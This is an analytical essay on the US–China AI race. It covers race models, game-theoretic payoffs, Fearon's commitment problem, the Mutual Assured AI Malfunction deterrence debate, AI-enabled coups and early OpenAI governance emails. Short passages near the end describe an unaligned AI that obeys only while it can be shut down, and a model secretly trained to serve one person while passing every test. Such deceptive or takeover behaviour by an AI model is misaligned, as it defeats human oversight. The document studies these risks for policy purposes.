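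More teams usually mean more danger, because the second-best of five teams is likely to be closer to the leader than the worse of two. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If the maximum capability is 10 instead of 2, the chance of disaster falls from about 1.3% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

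In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing, because nobody could tell how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today, companies can compare one another's public models within days of release, which moves the race toward the more dangerous cases in the table, although hidden internal models leave some uncertainty. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

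### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and then the race is over. A leader can't pause for six months to fix a flaw, which is mainly how Aschenbrenner would use a lead. Other teams can't steal from the leader or attack it. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, though in reality customers may prefer a system that reliably does what they ask.

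In the model, every team also understands the danger correctly. If the second team were instead sure that its AI would be safe however few precautions it took, it would cut its safety to 0 whenever this let it win, even if its enmity toward the leader were low. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep its own safety below its lead, *d*. With a lead of 0.2, its safety would have to be below 0.2, even at an enmity of 0.4. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to convince its rivals that the danger is real.

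Enmity can't go above 1 in the model, so no team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Some people talk as if they would prefer the disaster. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as calling Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk of AI", which, taken literally, ranks it above human extinction.

The direction of these effects should carry over to the real race, but the percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on these scales. A leader with a close and hostile rival has less room for precautions than one with a distant or friendly rival, and it matters who created the hostility.

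### The assumptions behind racing also make it dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions they think people who want to race must make. One is that superintelligence will give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman then try to show that racing would be a terrible idea if both assumptions were true.

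A superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it could defeat the world's armies and every rival AI a few months behind it. Katzke and Futerman think this is likely only if AI improves extremely fast around that level, because otherwise rivals would have time to copy the leader's work or interfere. But people are also most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones, and researchers would have little time to invent new methods. Losing control would also be extremely dangerous, because the system is assumed to be able to defeat any army, including its owner's.

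Racing could end badly in two other ways. Rivals who saw the advantage coming might start a war to prevent it. Better security doesn't solve this problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the project's work will have more reason to attack. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over rivals.

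Supporters of racing can reply that if a very fast takeoff is coming, some country will have to go through it, and it might as well be the most careful one. This is a good reply if the other countries would go ahead regardless. Katzke and Futerman think it misdescribes the choice states face.

Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. They point out that a superintelligence that killed everyone would not benefit the country that built it.

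### What winning alone is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use payoffs of the same kind. They first set out the race as its supporters see it, then lower two of the payoffs to reflect their own objections. The table shows what one country gets in each case. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
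|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the other country does. In the last row, a country should race only if it expects the other to race. If we take Katzke and Futerman's numbers literally, a country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* gets 10*p* on average by holding back, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth (about 11%). This is why they think inspections wouldn't have to be perfect for an agreement to work. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10 and the other numbers stayed the same, *p* would have to be above 50% for holding back to be better.

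In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's middle row, racing is never the worse choice, although they say it is no longer the dominant strategy. If the other country holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. For holding back to be the better choice, cooperation must bring benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, and they go on to argue that it does.

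The disagreement is mostly about the second column. Racing alone could well be worth more than mutual restraint if a country could build superintelligence alone, control it and keep its own political system intact, but winning would be worth very little if the country would probably lose control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, though a government would have to judge this before choosing a row.

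Governments in a trust dilemma could also race because their leaders wrongly think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a mistake that confident leaders are more likely to make.

### What a race does to safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider three reasons for speed that don't depend on China. AI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it sooner. Researchers may need to study powerful systems to learn how to align them, and AI may be able to do some of that research. If an intelligence explosion is possible, AGI may arrive soon after AI begins to speed up research.

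They answer the second reason by arguing that if racing doubled the speed of AI progress, each generation of AI would be at the frontier for half as long. Researchers would then have half the time to study it, or to use it in their work, before a more dangerous one replaced it. Safety research might get faster too, but companies in a race would want to use most of their people and AI systems on developing new abilities.

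Much safety research also relies on companies being able to delay an unsafe model. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities and hidden goals. If a company would release an unsafe model anyway for fear of falling behind, these tests give it little more than a clearer idea of what may go wrong.

Even perfect alignment would address only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, a takeover by misaligned AI. Someone could still misuse an aligned system or start a war to prevent a rival from getting one. A series of AI-driven shocks could still bring down society, or people could gradually hand power to AI. Responses to these other risks depend partly on laws, treaties and public debate, which can't become ten times faster just because AI progress does.

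Amodei's change of mind suggests that both sides are partly right. In 2023 it may have been worth developing more capable models, because researchers could learn little from the ones they had. He says researchers now have models worth studying but lack the time to study them. A supporter of racing could accept this and still want to race first and pause later. But that plan depends on a country being willing to stop near the end of the race, when it believes it has the most to gain and its rival is closest.

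### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the pause would come too late. In *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's coalition strategy, Tegmark (2024) writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but the race to AGI is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes. If the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

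Tegmark's main premise is that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. He thinks most alignment work has only taught chatbots not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also distrusts companies that claim to have a secret plan for controlling AGI, because a company that had one should want its competitors to use it. It would be better off losing to a controlled AGI than to an uncontrolled one.

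Tegmark proposes that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards. They couldn't build AGI until they could show, with numbers, that it was safe enough. He notes that regulators already require the chance of a nuclear meltdown to be below 0.0001% per year. Once America and China both had such standards, they could press other countries to adopt them.

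His boundary between tools and AGI has become harder to apply. Companies now sell agents that work on their own for long periods, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were well short of AGI. Standards based on what a system can do, and on how reliably its developer can stop it, might work better than a rule about which systems count as tools.

One reader of Tegmark's post thought the real disagreement was about which outcome is more likely and worse, losing control of AI or living under a permanent dictatorship. The reader guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Such estimates would explain how two people can agree that AGI is dangerous and disagree about racing. Someone who accepted them could reasonably take a large risk with AI to avoid a larger risk of tyranny, provided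 they had reason to think that winning the race would prevent tyranny.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China is competing in AI. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. NDTV reports that Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient, from chips to software, and that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have reduced the American lead. Chinese customers remotely rent the best American chips from data centres in Southeast Asia, and Huawei has bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government.

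All of this fits a country that is racing to superintelligence, but it also fits one with the much more ordinary goals of better factories, more exports and protection from American sanctions.

In 2025, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for evidence of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his conclusion that neither China's public rhetoric nor the public evidence on its investments supports the claim that it is racing. Transformer similarly reports evidence that the story of a race misrepresents China's priorities, and describes how American technology companies have used that story to argue against regulation and for military contracts. These findings aren't independent, because much of Transformer's article is based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

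China's behaviour over chips partly supports him. According to NDTV, Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and was determined to get it first, would probably buy every good chip it could. Beijing seems to be planning for a longer competition, or to be more afraid of depending on the United States than of falling a few months behind. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which would be odd in a winner-takes-all race.

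Ó hÉigeartaigh could examine only public evidence, so China could still have a secret programme. Katzke and Futerman think one would be very hard to hide, because its data centres would be visible to satellites. Their argument is convincing for a programme that uses enormous new sites, but less so for one spread across existing commercial data centres.

Some people think China couldn't win even if it tried. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect an American slowdown to hand China victory have misjudged China's capabilities. The title refers to the belief, common among Americans around 1960, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to lose the West its lead. These arguments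 are more reassuring for a slowdown of a few months than for the year or two that Amodei wants.

Advocates of racing can answer that China's present intentions are a poor basis for a plan. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI at some point, and a government can change its priorities much faster than its rival can rebuild a lost lead. A Chinese company could also reach superintelligence without the state deciding to race.

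But if China isn't racing yet, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that American racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by convincing Chinese leaders that they must race to avoid domination. They decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they don't think any country can be certain of that. However, this is the scenario that worries American leaders most, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer little guidance to a government that considers it 90% likely.

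### Staying ahead without speeding up

After Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, and why a country should expect to control AI strong enough to dominate the world.

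In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues take a milder position between racing and stopping. They want to extend the American lead over China to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks. They also want the government to prepare for slowing the riskiest research, though they aren't certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harms. In the race model, holding a rival back raises *d* without requiring the leader to cut its own safety, which makes chip controls much more attractive than a faster American programme.

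Chip controls may also raise *e*. China's state-run *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony" over the most advanced technology. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei's language makes cooperation harder even if his assessment is right. He suggests talking about the dangers that both countries face, as American and Soviet negotiators did during the Cold War.

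The controls are also hard to enforce. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has so far avoided harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and has not sanctioned Chinese companies found to have distilled American models. Part of the reason is that China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components, so Beijing could slow American AI development.

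## How rivals would respond

China could respond mildly to an American lead in AI, for example by withholding rare earths. But if Chinese leaders expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they might attack before it did. American leaders could promise never to use the advantage against China, but Chinese leaders would have little reason to trust that promise.

### The commitment problem

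James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), published thirty years before he wrote about AI and nuclear weapons, examines why rational states go to war. War is destructive, so two states that expect the same result from a war should both prefer a settlement close to that result. Fearon gives two main reasons why they may fight anyway. First, each state has private information about its strength and resolve, and can gain by lying about it. Second, states may face what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Even states that hide nothing may fail to settle if one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break the agreement.

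Suppose a leader and its rival are equally strong and share an income of $100 billion a year. Both count each year's money as worth 10% less than the previous year's, so all the income from now on is worth $1 trillion to them today. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, so war now is worth $500 billion to the rival, minus the cost of fighting.

If the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage next year, it could promise the rival half of each year's income forever, but nothing would force it to keep paying once it had the advantage. The most it can guarantee the rival is all of this year's income, $100 billion. The rival therefore does better by fighting now unless the war would cost it more than $400 billion.

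The leader can buy peace if its power grows in small steps, but not if it grows in one jump. If the rival's chance of winning will fall only to 45% next year, the leader can give it this year's $100 billion, and the rival can still bargain for roughly 45% of the remaining $900 billion. That comes to $505 billion, slightly more than the rival could expect from even a costless war.

A rival might attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia couldn't credibly promise to hold back once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it started the First World War by itself. The American officers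 who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb reasoned similarly.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. The post gives a country that alone developed superintelligence a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries can normally punish a treaty-breaker by cutting trade or military cooperation, but they couldn't punish a country that had such an advantage.

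The post suggests two possible remedies: better lie detection and a superintelligence that refuses to help its owner disempower other countries. Lie detection would help less than it seems to, because Fearon assumes that states know each other's motives. A president could sincerely intend to keep a treaty that the next president breaks. An AI that refused would be a real constraint only if foreign inspectors could confirm that its owner could not retrain it.

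Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up or sharing the source of its new strength, which in AI might mean sharing chips or models. But states would have to bargain over those too, and Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. A country that made concessions on chips would have less bargaining power in later negotiations.

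### When an attack pays

Whether a frightened rival would attack depends on what it has to lose and how well an attack would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it. Attacking the leader's AI project would have a 50% chance of stopping the project, but the rival would lose 20 whether or not the attack worked. If the rival thinks an unstopped project will lead to domination with probability *q*, its expected loss is 100*q* if it does nothing and 20 + 50*q* if it attacks. It should therefore attack if it thinks *q* is more than 40%.

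If the attack had only a 25% chance of working, *q* would have to be above 80%. If the rival's expected loss from attacking were more than 50, the attack would never be worthwhile, even if domination were certain. Nuclear weapons could easily raise that loss above 50. A 10% chance of starting a nuclear war in which the rival lost 400 would add 40 to the expected loss from attacking, bringing it to 60.

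The rival also has to think about timing. At a *q* of 50%, attacking now is slightly better than doing nothing, with an expected loss of 45 instead of 50. But suppose the leader is moving its computers underground, and an attack next year would work only 30% of the time. The expected loss from attacking would then be 55, so the rival would have to attack this year or not at all. A leader that starts to protect its data centres may therefore bring forward the attack it fears.

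The rival also fears that the leader will lose control of its AI, which would be as bad for the rival as domination. If it puts the chance of domination at 20% and the chance of loss of control at another 25%, the total is above the 40% threshold. The leader can't reduce the second risk by promising to use its power well, because it would no longer have that power.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a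 state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

Anyone trying to warn governments about AI faces an awkward choice. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader benefits from convincing its rivals that superintelligence is dangerous, because they then take more precautions. But rivals who believe superintelligence could kill everyone will probably also believe it could defeat their armies, which gives them a reason to attack the leader.

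### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this danger could be a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. If every state knows this in advance, none should make such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

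The responses escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on the rival's project. If it learns something alarming, it can secretly sabotage the project, for example by spoiling a training run. It can then openly launch cyberattacks on the project's computers or power supply, and after that strike the data centres with conventional weapons. The last step is to threaten or begin a wider conflict. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival several chances to stop.

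MAIM needs four conditions to work:

1. States can see what their rivals' AI projects are doing.
2. The projects stay vulnerable, so that a threat to disrupt them is believable.
3. States have a shared understanding of which activities would provoke sabotage.
4. Each side can control how far a conflict escalates.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the first two conditions largely hold already, because the biggest projects need huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. They want states to keep these data centres vulnerable instead of putting them in bunkers. This is a version of Fearon's remedy, since the leader would deliberately limit its new strength to give others less reason to attack. The proposal also rules out the kind of secret, heavily guarded national project that Aschenbrenner wanted.

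### The threshold

The most direct critique came in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy. In nuclear deterrence, everyone can recognize the event that calls for retaliation. The paper argues that AI has no such event, because a country can approach superintelligence by many small improvements, none of which seems worth a war.

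Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the start of fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, is a suitable threshold. They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be exact to deter attacks. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid.

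The reply shows that a vague threat can deter, but the example also supports the critics' case. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat, from the 2018 American nuclear policy review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American data centre. The threshold is also less clear than it sounds, because a company could keep a few people in charge of a process that AI had almost entirely taken over.

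David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that recursion might be too late a threshold, because AI could go from recursion to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that if those projections are wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier threshold. An earlier threshold would leave more time to respond, but states would have to attack projects that were further from being dangerous, and their leaders would be less sure that an attack was necessary.

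### What rivals can see and stop

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals can't observe AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which model its computers are training or what that model can do. Sudden advances could catch a state by surprise, and faulty intelligence could lead it to attack a harmless project.

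Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but say they come from the race itself. They argue that states would spy on one another and make mistakes with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives them reasons to agree on inspections. This is a fair answer to people who blame MAIM for the dangers, but not to those who doubt it would work, because a state that can't tell whether a rival has crossed the threshold can't reliably punish it for doing so.

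Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training to another one, and that future projects may spread their work across many sites. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments suggested that stealing the leader's model should also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would be much less provocative than a missile strike, but it would give more actors access to a dangerous model.

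Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Those efforts have failed so far, and unlike the United States or China, Iran can't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a deeper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to keep the project.

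Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to the leader and stopping is worth nothing. Successful sabotage would prevent the leader from finishing and ruin equipment worth 10. If sabotage works half the time, carrying on is worth 45 on average, so the leader carries on. It would stop only if sabotage worked more than about 91% of the time. But if stopping also brought an agreement worth 50 to the leader, such as a share in the benefits of a slower joint programme, it would stop if sabotage worked more than about 45% of the time.

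This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence and cooperation can strengthen each other. They hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace for some years and push states toward inspections and enforceable agreements, but they don't expect it to work forever. They also say MAIM can be useful against a state that races anyway, because that state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning about its intentions.

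MAIM can lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own plan. In the example with the agreement, if sabotage works half the time, the leader does best to stop, and the rival does best to leave the leader alone as long as it stops. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* therefore goes too far when it calls MAIM "demonstrably false" for not leading to such an equilibrium. But this result depends on numbers nobody knows, and the two sides may guess them differently.

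Escalation seems to be the least secure condition. The country under attack may not accept that the attacker is following an escalation ladder. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people see training AI as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. The leader could also threaten massive retaliation against any sabotage, which Wildeford and Delaney call risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But it took a world war and two atomic bombs to change that norm, and states may have to operate MAIM before norms about AI have changed.

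### Uncertainty about who is ahead

States can also fight because they disagree about which of them is stronger. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this more likely, because nobody can count AI capability as they count aircraft or missiles, and tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. Each side could enter a war believing it had a good chance of winning, and one might not know that its opponent had already broken into its computer systems.

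Fearon describes a case like this from 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. The two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan knew more about its own reformed army and, thanks to good spies, about Russia's weaknesses. It would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia saw no need to offer one. Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder, so it attacked.

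A country with a hidden lead in AI-assisted hacking would be in Japan's position. It couldn't show its rival which systems it could enter, because the rival would then secure them.

Rendall and colleagues also worry about a crisis in which leaders have to act quickly on huge amounts of AI-generated information, some of it false. A state that feared it was falling behind might let AI control part of its decision to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated that decision with its "dead hand" system. The most likely place for such a crisis is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States already disagree about the island's status, and a race would give both another reason to fight over it.

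### Kreps's case for a quicker approach

The political scientist Sarah Kreps agrees that uncertainty is dangerous, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the RAND collection that includes Fearon's, she argues that the long, ambiguous approach to AGI is the most dangerous time, because states don't know what their rivals can do or where they would draw the line, and so assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker approach would shorten this period, as long as states could see roughly how far their rivals had got.

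Kreps also expects AGI to help, because a government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its own economy. If several governments ran simulations with similar methods and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread one another.

Kreps's argument depends on moderate openness. Developers would have to publish test results and reveal roughly how much computing power they used, though they could keep their designs secret. She admits that a state that opened up alone might be at a disadvantage. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that competition makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and it would be surprising if the same competition made them more open. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many experts now expect it within a decade, so the long delay that worries her may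 not happen.

The nuclear comparison also supports her argument less than it appears to. The crises over Korea and Cuba came after both superpowers had nuclear weapons, so acquiring them did not end the uncertainty about how a rival would use them.

The more serious problem is that Kreps addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. Openness reduces private information, but a commitment problem remains even if both sides know everything. If rapid progress toward AGI also shifted military power rapidly, the situation would resemble the example in which the leader gains everything in one year and can't offer enough to keep the peace. Kreps might reply that AGI is more like shared infrastructure than a weapon that gives its owner dominance. If she is right, a rival has much less to fear, but the rival also has to believe that she is right.

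### Fear and secrecy

In the attack calculation, *q* is the rival's own estimate of the leader's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the real chance is 5%, because Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive. If Chinese leaders have read Aschenbrenner and put it at 50%, they still have a reason to attack. An American president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" may mean to encourage American companies, but he also gives Beijing evidence for the higher figure.

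Openness could correct such a mistake, though it can also make an attack more likely. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a closed project is a bid for dominance. The chance of domination is 90% if it is and 5% if it isn't, so *q* is about 48% and the rival attacks. If inspectors could find out which kind of project it was, the rival would attack only if it was a bid for dominance, which would halve the chance of an attack. But if the rival began with only a 30% suspicion, *q* would be about 31% and it would leave a closed project alone. Inspection would then raise the chance of an attack from zero to 30%.

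A harmless project therefore has good reason to let inspectors in, and a rival can treat a refusal as a bad sign. But harmless projects also have secrets worth stealing, so a refusal doesn't prove that a project is dangerous.

Trying to end the acute risk period by winning the AI race would alarm rivals more than any other strategy. The careful developer needs secrecy to keep its lead, but outsiders could not tell a secret project from a bid for world domination. Inspections would not reassure them, because inspectors would find that the project really was trying to gain enough power to stop every other country's AI programme.

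## What the holder of a decisive advantage would do with it

Even inspectors who could see everything inside an AI project couldn't tell what its leaders would do with their power ten years after gaining a decisive advantage. Supporters of the strategy need some answer to this, because ending the acute risk period would do little good if it led to a permanent dictatorship.

### The hopeful case

In the hopeful case, the holder stops everyone from building AI that could cause a catastrophe, leaves other choices open, and eventually gives its power back. MIRI's stable period requires at least the first two, since people can't take their time deciding humanity's future if the holder has already decided it.

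Bostrom gives reasons to think a winner could rule lightly. A singleton, like a liberal democracy, could contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own goals, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. He thinks a singleton need not be as rigid and meddlesome as a large bureaucracy. A good one might deliberately preserve very different societies, so that if one went wrong, its people could learn from the others.

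For example, a restrained winner might inspect data centres and license chip factories everywhere but let Brazil set its own taxes. Staying this restrained could get harder with time. If the cost of building dangerous AI halved every year, a project that cost $10 billion at first would cost about $10 million after ten years. The inspectors might then have to watch thousands of organizations instead of a dozen, including some in ordinary office buildings.

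Giving the power back would also be hard. If the winner dismissed its inspectors while people could still build dangerous AI, the acute risk period would begin again. The winner would have to hand the inspectors over to a successor, perhaps a council of elected governments, which could then abuse the same power. It could step down without a successor only if something else, such as very good defences, had made the inspections unnecessary.

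### If the AI is not aligned

The hopeful case assumes that the builders control their AI. If the AI is unaligned, it holds the decisive strategic advantage, and its builders' good character makes no difference to what happens next. The builders may not realize this at first, and could spend months planning how to give back power they never had, because an unaligned AI might follow orders for as long as they could shut it down.

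*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A commenter on the forum version argued that such an attempt would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

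The same commenter thought it would be a hopeful sign for alignment if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person the power. This would be real evidence that alignment was working, but a misaligned AI that expected to be much stronger in a year could also hand over the power and wait.

A careful developer carrying out a pivotal act would face a milder version of the plotters' problem. It would have less to hide from its own staff, so it could let more people watch the AI, but it would still need secrecy and speed.

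### If a company or its leader controls the AI

Rulers have always needed other people to obey them. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Many officials refused to carry out its orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within a week.

Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this check. If AI systems flew drones, collected taxes and monitored the streets, a leader would not need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. A head of state could openly replace them with AI systems that obeyed him instead of the law.

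The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve him while behaving normally in every test. If that model helped build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. Governments might later install its successors in armies and ministries without knowing whom those models served.

Exclusive access is a third danger. A few people at the top of a company or government project might have the only AI that can plan a coup, break into military networks and design new weapons. They could run millions of copies while everyone else relied on much weaker systems. Katja Grace thought a small group within the American atomic bomb project would have struggled to dominate the world. Such a group would have needed bomber crews, mechanics and a friendly air base, but a group with AI might need far fewer helpers.

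Armies and governments still depend on people for nearly everything, so nobody could rule through AI alone today. Someone planning a coup would also have to hide it from colleagues, rival companies and the security services. But these obstacles weaken as governments and companies automate, and governments may automate their armies quickly if they fear that rival governments are doing so.

A coup of this kind could also change who holds a decisive strategic advantage. If a democracy won the race and its president then seized power, the advantage would belong to one person rather than to the constitutional government that voters had trusted.

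### What OpenAI's founders feared

The people building frontier AI have worried about one another in this way for more than a decade. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

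Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in late 2015. By the summer of 2017, its leaders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. Musk wanted to be the new company's chief executive, own more than half of it and control it at the start. On 20 September, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed him and Altman to object. OpenAI (2024) published the email.

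Sutskever and Brockman wrote that one goal of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, and told Musk it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiations showed how much absolute control mattered to him, and that he might keep it even if he didn't currently intend to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals.

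Musk's proposal shows why they worried about more than his intentions. He expected his control to end quickly, as the board grew to 12 or 16 people and his influence fell to about a quarter. But he would have had the right to appoint four of the first seven directors, and all but one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new one. If his four appointees voted together, they could have blocked anyone he disliked, so he could have limited how fast his control shrank.

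Musk had apparently told the others that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed in an email, arguing that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. Musk replied nine minutes later with "Discussions are over" and stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

The email is good evidence of what the founders feared, because they wrote it years before any lawsuit. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* confirms that it emerged in the case. The email doesn't show that Musk would have become a dictator. OpenAI chose which messages to publish while he was suing it, and some of its other claims are supported mostly by its own account. For example, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that when the founders discussed succession, Musk surprised them by talking about his children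 controlling AGI.

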